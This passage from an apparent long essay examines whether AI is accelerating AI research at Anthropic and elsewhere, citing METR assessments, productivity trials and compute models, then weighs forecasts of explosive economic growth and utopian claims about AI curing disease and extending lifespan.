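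METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about the start of the acceleration, but they disagree about why Anthropic's progress is still fast. The faster pace has lasted at OpenAI too, so its persistence at Anthropic does not favour either side. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot evaluate them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI has made researchers more productive but argues that it deserves less than half the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly get through more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a formula in which progress in software is proportional to

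labour^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If only labour rises above its old trend, it must rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If research computing rises in the same proportion, doubling both is enough, and labour then accounts for 55% of the effect, even ignoring every other influence. METR's finding on training compute does not directly address this, because Tadepalli is counting the chips that run experiments. The dispute matters for the intelligence explosion because a feedback loop that needs ever more chips cannot go faster than people can build and pay for them.

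### Task time horizons

Before the assessment, METR was best known for its time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the eight-hour tasks, and those tasks are mostly programming, so the horizon does not mean that the model can do anyone's job for a day.

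METR's time horizon grows roughly exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point. By April 2026, after METR had revised its tasks, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave estimates of 4 and 4.5 months from two of its forecasters. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at three and a half months, which is more than tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold at the old seven months. The same post notes that the Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, well before METR thinks AI was doing much to accelerate Anthropic's research, so a doubling of pace can evidently have other causes.

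METR can only use self-contained tasks that it can time a person doing and score by a fixed rule. This excludes much of what researchers do, such as deciding which question deserves a month's work or noticing that a project has gone wrong. METR's original study found that models do worse on messier tasks but improve at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. The suite is also small. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* counts 170 tasks, of which 66 take a person at most thirty seconds and only seven are complex pieces of AI research.

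The measurement is weakest at long time horizons, which the best models have now reached. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, so METR had too few failures to put an upper bound on the model's time horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact.

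### Trials, surveys and lines of code

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI made experienced open-source developers faster, allowing it on some tasks and forbidding it on others. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, but it tested tools that are now long out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the results probably understate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it had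 no reliable way to time developers who ran several agents at once. From talking to participants, Becker and colleagues think AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but they did not trust the new data enough to say by how much.

Surveys avoid the refusals but again rely on people's impressions. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and partly because people have trouble answering such questions accurately. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately. When AI makes someone much faster at tasks that would not have been worth doing by hand, the gain in speed is much larger than the gain in useful work.

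Anthropic also publishes a count of its code, and the rise that Jack Clark cited in Bangkok comes from the same kind of measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what that implies for research. Suppose coding and everything else (thinking, running experiments, talking to colleagues) matter equally, so that

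research output = √(code × other work)

If AI multiplies code output by eight and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this estimate changes little if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. He concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done.

The weak point in Kwa's estimate is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they used AI. Correcting for this reduces Kwa's figure from 2.8 to 2.1. His colleague Nate Rush thought the real increase in code might be nearer 2.5-fold than eightfold once barely useful code was also excluded. That would reduce Kwa's figure to about 1.6, the square root of 2.5. Others at METR also disagreed with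 Kwa's conclusion. Even a 2.8-fold speedup of researchers would not have made Anthropic as a whole progress 2.8 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa guessed that the overall pace would double when researchers were sped up about 3.5-fold.

### Google's figures and Anthropic's threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index rose at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

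The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious a month later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements can both be true, because if each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep up its old pace. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the last trend Google reported was flat.

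Anthropic's position also moved over the autumn. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold in the company's safety policy, which is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might well be above it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

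METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic then said in its filing for a stock-market flotation that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and added that it was not relying on observations of current models.

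This is a weaker claim than saying that AI has doubled the pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks observations also show that the threshold has been crossed. Much depends on how strictly one reads the second part. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has sped progress up about 1.7-fold, which is less than double, but doubling is well within the range of error.

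### From one doubling to the next

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from larger training runs and better methods, and their growth rates add together. If methods used to supply half the growth and training runs keep growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If methods supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for other uncertainties, she uses a range of two to three. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, the increase in researchers' productivity must be the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because several months of fast progress have used up easier ideas, keeping up the pace now requires an even larger increase in productivity, perhaps tenfold.

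Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR itself has doubts about staff surveys. Kwa guessed in July that 3.5-fold would be enough for the same doubling, so the answer varies by a factor of three depending on the model. But if Cotra is roughly right and the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

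Mowshowitz draws much the same conclusion, that "full" recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He was surprised mainly that other people were surprised. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to 2027, because the measured pace is faster than the one in *AI 2027*. Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

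The claim depends mostly on the word "compounds", and METR's ratio provides little evidence for or against compounding. Fitting two straight lines gives one pace before October 2025 and one after, but cannot show whether the second pace is still rising. If a laboratory has just doubled its pace, and the next doubling requires two years' worth of progress at the old pace, that doubling will take one year at the new pace. The pace after that depends on how much progress each further doubling requires.

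| Progress needed for each further doubling of pace | From 2 to 4 times | From 4 to 8 times | From 8 to 16 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same each time | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice as much each time | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Four times as much each time | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

The first row is an explosion, in which the pace of progress would become infinite after two years if nothing stopped it. In the third row, progress keeps getting faster, but each doubling takes longer than the last. All three rows start from the same measured doubling. A fourth case also starts there, but the pace then stays at twice the old rate, as nostalgebraist's explanation would suggest.

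Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the assessment provides a lot of evidence about the first stage, since a moderate rise in the index brought a large rise in labour. For the second stage, it counts against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour almost useless, but the shortage could still limit the value of extra labour later. It provides only a little evidence about the third. He therefore considerably shortened his estimate of the time until AI research is fully automated, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion.

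Davidson's reading of the second stage assumes that growth in computing power has not accelerated, but Tadepalli argues that growth in the part used for research has. If Tadepalli is right, the assessment no longer tests what labour can do without extra chips, and some of Davidson's update should be reversed. Anthropic has the figures that would decide this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing power, how much of their AI research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. The share of research that AI performs would be less informative on this point, because AI can write most of the code while the pace stays the same, as at Google.

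A second change in the slope would be much better evidence of compounding than the first, especially if it appeared in several companies' models while research computing stayed on trend. METR or Anthropic could also estimate the gain in labour at several dates, to see whether each further point on the index adds more to productivity or less. Since developers will no longer work without AI, a trial could randomly assign research projects to either last year's model or the newest, and have judges who don't know which model was used compare what the researchers learned.

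## Whether advanced AI would cause runaway economic growth

American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. The fourth singularitarian claim is that AI will break this pattern. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, compares forecasts that range from AI adding 0.1% to annual growth over a decade to AI adding 30%.

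An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in two years and eight months and is about fifty times as large after fifteen years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), two economists advise people to ask first how much richer they expect everyone to be in fifteen years, and then to work out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. People in the AI industry often expect far more. Dario Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30% and beyond, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, of "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

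### Machines that replace workers

Economists describe an economy with a production function, which relates its output to the resources it uses. A standard one is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software), L is labour, and A is the efficiency with which people combine them. A rises as people have new ideas. The exponent α is also the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about 0.4 in the United States.

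If people double the machines but not the workforce, output rises by only 32%. Each extra machine adds less than the last, and eventually all new investment goes to replacing machines that wear out. So saving alone can't keep living standards rising, and long-run growth depends on ideas.

Automation weakens this limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats production as a set of tasks, some of which machines can do in place of people. As machines take over more tasks, α rises. If A grows at a rate g, output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α). With g at 1.2%, output per person grows 2% a year when α is 0.4, 12% when α is 0.9 and 30% when α is 0.96, even though ideas arrive no faster.

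If machines can do everything, α is 1, labour drops out, and Y = AK. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes this as the AK model, in which returns to capital don't diminish. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at sA − δ. This is ordinary exponential growth if A is constant.

Growth with advanced AI may not even be fast. A dollar of American capital now yields roughly 33 cents of output a year. If people invest a fifth of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, an AK economy (one in which output is proportional to capital) with that yield grows at a little under 2% a year. To reach 30%, a dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year, or people would have to invest a much larger share of output. A $50,000 robot that did $90,000 worth of work a year would be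 productive enough, provided there was that much work for every copy of it.

If A, the productivity of the machines, also rises, output grows faster than exponentially. When ideas arrive at a steady rate, the growth rate rises exponentially, but output stays finite at every date. If machines also produce the ideas, more output buys more machines, which find more ideas and so make all the machines more productive. Aghion and his co-authors show that when machines do all the work in both production and research, output in the model can become infinite by a finite date.

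This feedback is stronger than the one in software alone. With a fixed stock of chips, an explosion requires the returns to research, λ, to exceed β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. When people can also build more machines, A's growth rate settles near λ/β times that of capital, which is roughly proportional to A. So A grows in proportion to its own square, which makes its growth hyperbolic. If ideas quickly get harder to find, the explosion comes later but still happens. Shortages of energy and materials would eventually stop it, well short of infinity. Anton Korinek, an economist who leads research at Anthropic, warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026).

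Some models produce very fast growth long before machines do every task. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated growth can exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year when it does roughly 50 to 70% of them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* presents a model with a threshold of just 13%. The paper acknowledges that this low figure depends on a production function like the one above, which assumes that slow human work cannot hold back total output.

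### Weak links

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those whose productivity rises slowly, including many services, grow. Food became cheap, and people spent the savings on services such as medical care and schooling. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

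In a simple model, half of all spending goes on work that machines can do and half on work that only people can do. The outputs of the two halves are M and H, and both start at 1. If spending shares stay fixed, total output is √(M × H). If the halves are complements, as researchers and computing power may be, a suitable formula is 2/(1/M + 1/H). In the table, H stays at 1 while M rises.

| Output of the machines' half | Total, with fixed spending shares | Total, with complements | Share of spending on people's half, with complements |
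| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.00 | 99.9% |

With complements, a thousandfold improvement in half the economy doesn't quite double the total. If M grows by 30% a year, the total grows by 13% in the first year and about 2% in the tenth. With fixed shares, it grows by 14% every year. The example slightly understates the possible gain because it holds the supply of human work fixed. If machines displaced all the workers in their half and those workers moved to the other half, H would double and the ceiling on the total would rise from 2 to 4.

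Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 model, has since made this mechanism, which he calls weak links, the centre of his work on AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his favourite illustration, that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices at once, he writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Growth might then pass 5% a year, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of the journal version.

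Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tested the idea against American history. They attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that within individual tasks the productivity of capital has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The gain from automating a task therefore grows over time. Their simulated results include output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026).

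Jones and Tonetti accept that explosive growth is possible and disagree with the optimists mainly about when it would happen. In their fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then because of much earlier automation. Past growth can't settle the disagreement, because every earlier machine left most thinking to people, and the economists' estimates come from a period in which no machine could take over the remaining weak links one after another.

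### Factories and freight

Physical production may contain the weak links that are hardest to fix. In July 2026, George Hotz, a programmer whose company, comma, makes electronic hardware, raised this objection to a scenario called *AI 2040*. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he says he believed in a sudden take-off until he tried to make things. He says that suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, and cheap freight from China spends three weeks on a boat that no amount of intelligence will speed up. Making a chip takes three months, he adds, and "humans are barely in the loop".

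Hotz is right about delays, but a delay doesn't limit quantity. A chip plant works on many thousands of chips at once, so it can produce a steady stream even if each one takes three months. The delay that matters for growth is the time an economy needs to double its plants, power stations and mines. An economy growing at 30% a year would have to double them every two years and eight months, and a single advanced chip plant often takes longer than that to build.

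The usual reply is that AI will also do physical work. In his 2026 paper, Jones asks what would follow if AI handled every cognitive task and AI with advanced robots handled every physical one, more cheaply than people. Robots could build plants day and night, and software that ran a whole supply chain could order a part before anyone noticed a shortage. This would save the most time where construction waits for electricians or email replies, and much less in chemical processes and ocean crossings. The robots would also need motors and chips from the same supply chains, so even a successful robot industry would probably double in size slowly at first.

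### From 0.66% to 15%

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, who won that year's Nobel prize in economics, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Liang (2026), in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, an article for Chinese readers, explains that the method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Acemoglu put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 14%. The multiplication is sound for small changes, but he took the inputs from studies of early AI tools. If AI could profitably do 30% of tasks and save 30% on each, the same calculation would give 9%.

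Later estimates cover a wider range. In 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas projected that AI would raise the long-run growth trend from 1.9% to 2.1% a year. Moneywise notes that the bank's chart also includes two singularity scenarios, one good and one bad. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers from investment that AI could add 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative growth by 2030. Investors can be wrong, and even if they are right, the range is consistent with either a strong decade or a transformation of the economy.

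*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with three scenarios for 2030. Korinek and Jones both work for Anthropic, Jones while on leave from Stanford. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, it does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. The economist Diane Coyle, in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), gives growth in the middle scenario as 5.4%. For comparison, she notes that the spread of the internet helped take American growth to around 5% in the late 1990s. She likens the extreme scenario to China's long boom, but China averaged about 10% a year and was catching up with technology that other countries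 already had.

Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is "extremely unlikely" in the next ten to fifteen years and regard 4 to 5% as a more reasonable guess. They are not sceptical about the technology, and expect the explosion in AI's capabilities to continue. But they argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on human company, land or anything else machines can't supply.
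3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second condition is Baumol's point again and looks like the hardest to satisfy. The fifth may not be strictly necessary. In the AK model, an economy that invests 20% of its output can grow at 10% without any new ideas if each dollar of capital produces 75 cents of output a year. The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Jones makes the related point that an economy of weak links gains slowly from improving one link but can lose a great deal if someone breaks one, for instance by hacking the financial system.

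Moll has also bet on his view. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its peak from a year or more earlier. Using the peak excludes rebounds from recessions, and only human beings count as persons. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Growth of 12% would fall short of the threshold, so Moll would win the bet even though the forecast in his post would be wrong.

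### Nordhaus's tests and the figures for 2026

William Nordhaus, another Nobel prize-winning economist, proposed looking for early signs of a singularity in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he tested whether cheap computing was replacing other goods and inputs. If it was, information technology should take a growing share of spending as its price falls (the question of elasticity that Quiggin raised), capital's share of income should rise towards 100%, and productivity growth should accelerate. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share had been rising, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near.

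Productivity data do not yet show runaway growth. *AI: Exponential hype meets a linear reality?* (Lisdorf, 2026) cites an analysis by *The Economist* which found American productivity growth broadly in line with its average since 1950. In late November, Wolfers (2026) was "still waiting for AI's productivity boom" in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt*. Information technology's share of American output has stayed below 5% since the 1980s. Capital's share is about 40%, and in the extreme Anthropic scenario it would rise to 55% within four years, which would be easy to notice.

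Output growth also looks ordinary. Statisticians revised the annual growth rate for the second quarter of 2026 to 2.2%, from a first estimate of 1.5%. That day Elon Musk, who had earlier endorsed Douglas's message about economic doublings, guessed that growth in 2027 would exceed 3.3%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). That is well above mainstream forecasts but far below a doubling. The labour market is weak but not in crisis. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

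The figures on new firms are the most unusual. Besides the jump in sign-ups that persuaded Stripe's founders, Kahn reports that the median business that joined Stripe in 2026 was earning 50% more than the 2025 intake had at the same stage. But Stripe's customers are firms that take payments online, which are only part of the economy, and a company that switches to Stripe from a competitor adds nothing to national output. Broader census data show that the number of new one-person firms is up 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger ones has stayed roughly flat. AI agents may be letting people run businesses without hiring, and some people may also have started businesses because they could not find a job.

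GDP is an imperfect measure of AI's economic effects. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the enormous spending on data centres, and can understate the wider benefits. For example, firms often record the cost of training a model as a running expense, although the model is an asset they will use for years.

Ordinary economic figures today do not rule out a later acceleration. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and it appeared there less than ten years later. Imas, who now works at Google DeepMind, finds the economy "almost remarkably unchanged" despite exponential gains in what AI agents can do. He and his colleagues think the larger change may not come until agents can work well together, and they expect it to appear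 in wages before employment.

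## The good future that utopians promise

Utopians promise more than a much larger economy, which could still leave many people ill or poor. They expect advanced AI to end most disease and poverty, and some expect it to end ageing too. Ray Kurzweil, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen have each written a widely read account of this future. They differ on when it will arrive, how dangerous the transition will be, and whether people will stay biologically human.

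### Four pictures of the future

Kurzweil promises the most. He expects people to "live as long as we want" after the singularity, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2025 book chapter about him (not Amodei's essay of the same title). People would first reach what he calls longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds at least a year to their remaining lives for every year that passes. In 2024 he said that diligent people would get there by 2029. Life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen by about three months a year since the mid-nineteenth century, so the pace would have to quadruple within three years. In 2009 he predicted that technology would restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which doesn't seem to have happened. He also thinks that people will merge with machines and that the nonbiological part of their minds will eventually do most of the thinking.

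Amodei's own *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, starts with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He then asks how much extra intelligence helps with each kind of task, and lists five things that limit its returns:

- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
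- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no one can predict them far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Nobody can break the laws of physics.

Because of these limits, Amodei rejects the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in days. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the same limits will make the effect on the rest of science smaller than people imagine. He forecasts a "compressed 21st century", in which biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after such an AI arrives. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that enough talented researchers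 could make them ten times as often. If everything else continued at the old pace, biology would then move at least 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years of progress, which is near the bottom of his range.

As evidence, he says that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use for gene editing. The example is less clear than he suggests, because biologists could work out that bacteria use CRISPR to recognise viruses only once they had sequenced enough viral genomes to compare. Cleverer people might have been faster, but they would also have needed that data.

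In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman also relies on feedback loops outside the laboratory. Profits from AI pay for more data centres, and once people have built the first million humanoid robots, those robots could run the mines and factories needed to make more. He correctly expected AI to produce novel insights in 2026, as it has in mathematics. He writes that people could in theory have anything else given "abundant intelligence and energy (and good governance)", but good governance is the hardest of these conditions to meet.

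In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) gives markets the main role. He expects cheap intelligence and cheap energy to lower prices until physical goods cost as little as pencils. He says he is no utopian, because he takes people as they are, yet he believes more technology can solve any material problem. He wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply that by a thousand. For today's population, that would take power equal to about 40% of the sunlight striking the Earth. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, so people would have to use most of it off Earth.

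| | When | Main danger | What becomes of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Misuse of new technologies, which better defences can contain | They merge with machines |
| Amodei | Five to ten years after powerful AI, which he thought might come in 2026 | AI that acts against people, or that helps autocrats | They live much longer and control their own biology |
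| Altman | The 2030s | AI that doesn't do what people want, then concentrated power | Most live much as before, but some "plug in" |
| Andreessen | No date | Slowing down | They multiply, and remain masters of their machines |

Altman proposes first to solve the alignment problem, so that developers can guarantee AI will pursue what people really want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to reassure readers when the default outcome is clearly not fine. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded each sentence of fourteen texts by AI executives. He found that the executives often acknowledge a risk just before proposing more technology to deal with it, though some trust technology much less critically than others. The coding can't establish their motives. Altman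 doesn't claim to have solved alignment. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him as saying that he gets nervous when he hears that people think they have solved it well enough.

### From an idea to an approved drug

Medicine is the easiest of these promises to check, because the path from idea to treatment is well known. Researchers choose a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and look for a molecule that acts on it. They refine the molecule and test it in cells and animals, then in three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the usual trial sizes, citing the FDA, the American drug regulator. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000.

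In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated that a successful drug takes about 13.5 years from the choice of target to launch. The table compares their figures with two possible futures. In the first, AI makes the search for a molecule ten times as fast and changes nothing else. The second also assumes that AI halves the time spent on animal tests and human trials by removing all the time spent on recruitment, administration and analysis, and that regulators decide within six months.

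| Step | Years now | Faster design only | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Application and approval | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9.45 | 4.7 |

Faster drug design alone saves four years, or 30%, and even instant design would save only a third. The best case saves nearly nine years, or 65%. Most of the remaining time is spent with patients taking the drug and doctors waiting to see its effects.

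Amodei thinks drugs could get through clinical trials in about a year. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and standard sample-size calculations support this. To compare two equal groups by the usual standards of evidence, researchers need roughly 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 1 needs about 16.

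But a strong drug doesn't make a slow disease develop faster. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised for emergency use in under a year. Pfizer's main trial had more than 40,000 participants and finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that 170 of them caught the disease within four months. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait years for untreated people to develop the disease. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without knowing that they had. He hopes that biological markers of ageing could replace the wait, but researchers would first have to check that the markers predict how long people live.

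Reducing the failure rate of drugs may matter more than developing them faster. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30% of those pass phase 3, so about 6% get through all three. If AI could double the phase 2 success rate by better predicting which drugs would work, the same number of phase 1 trials would yield twice as many treatments, even if none arrived sooner.

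### "Relics of the past"

In September 2026 Amodei predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). Claude had just discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes, the kind of discovery his 2024 argument depends on. In November he went further, saying in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock-market flotation that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called this impossible (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). In another video, quoted by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, Amodei acknowledged that it might take fifteen years.

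For a drug to win approval by November 2036 on the usual timetable, researchers would have had to choose its target in 2023. If AI speeds up only the design, they have until the middle of 2027. In the best case, they have until early 2032. A cure for one of these diseases by 2036 is therefore possible if researchers have the right idea within about five years. Ridding the world of the disease is much harder. Smallpox was declared eradicated in 1980, 184 years after Edward Jenner's first vaccination. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year.

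Amodei was more careful in his 2024 essay. He expected some rare cancers to persist, thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and counted his timeline only from the arrival of powerful AI. Even so, his cancer figures are slightly inconsistent. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that a compressed century could cut them by 95% or more. A century at that rate would cut them by 87%, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years.

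Amodei also thinks that doubling life expectancy to 150 would be "on trend", because it nearly doubled in the twentieth century. Most of that rise came from saving children. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so halving the risk at every age adds only about eight years of life. To add 75 years this way, doctors would have to cut the risk more than 600-fold. Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would take different methods, and points to drugs that already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%.

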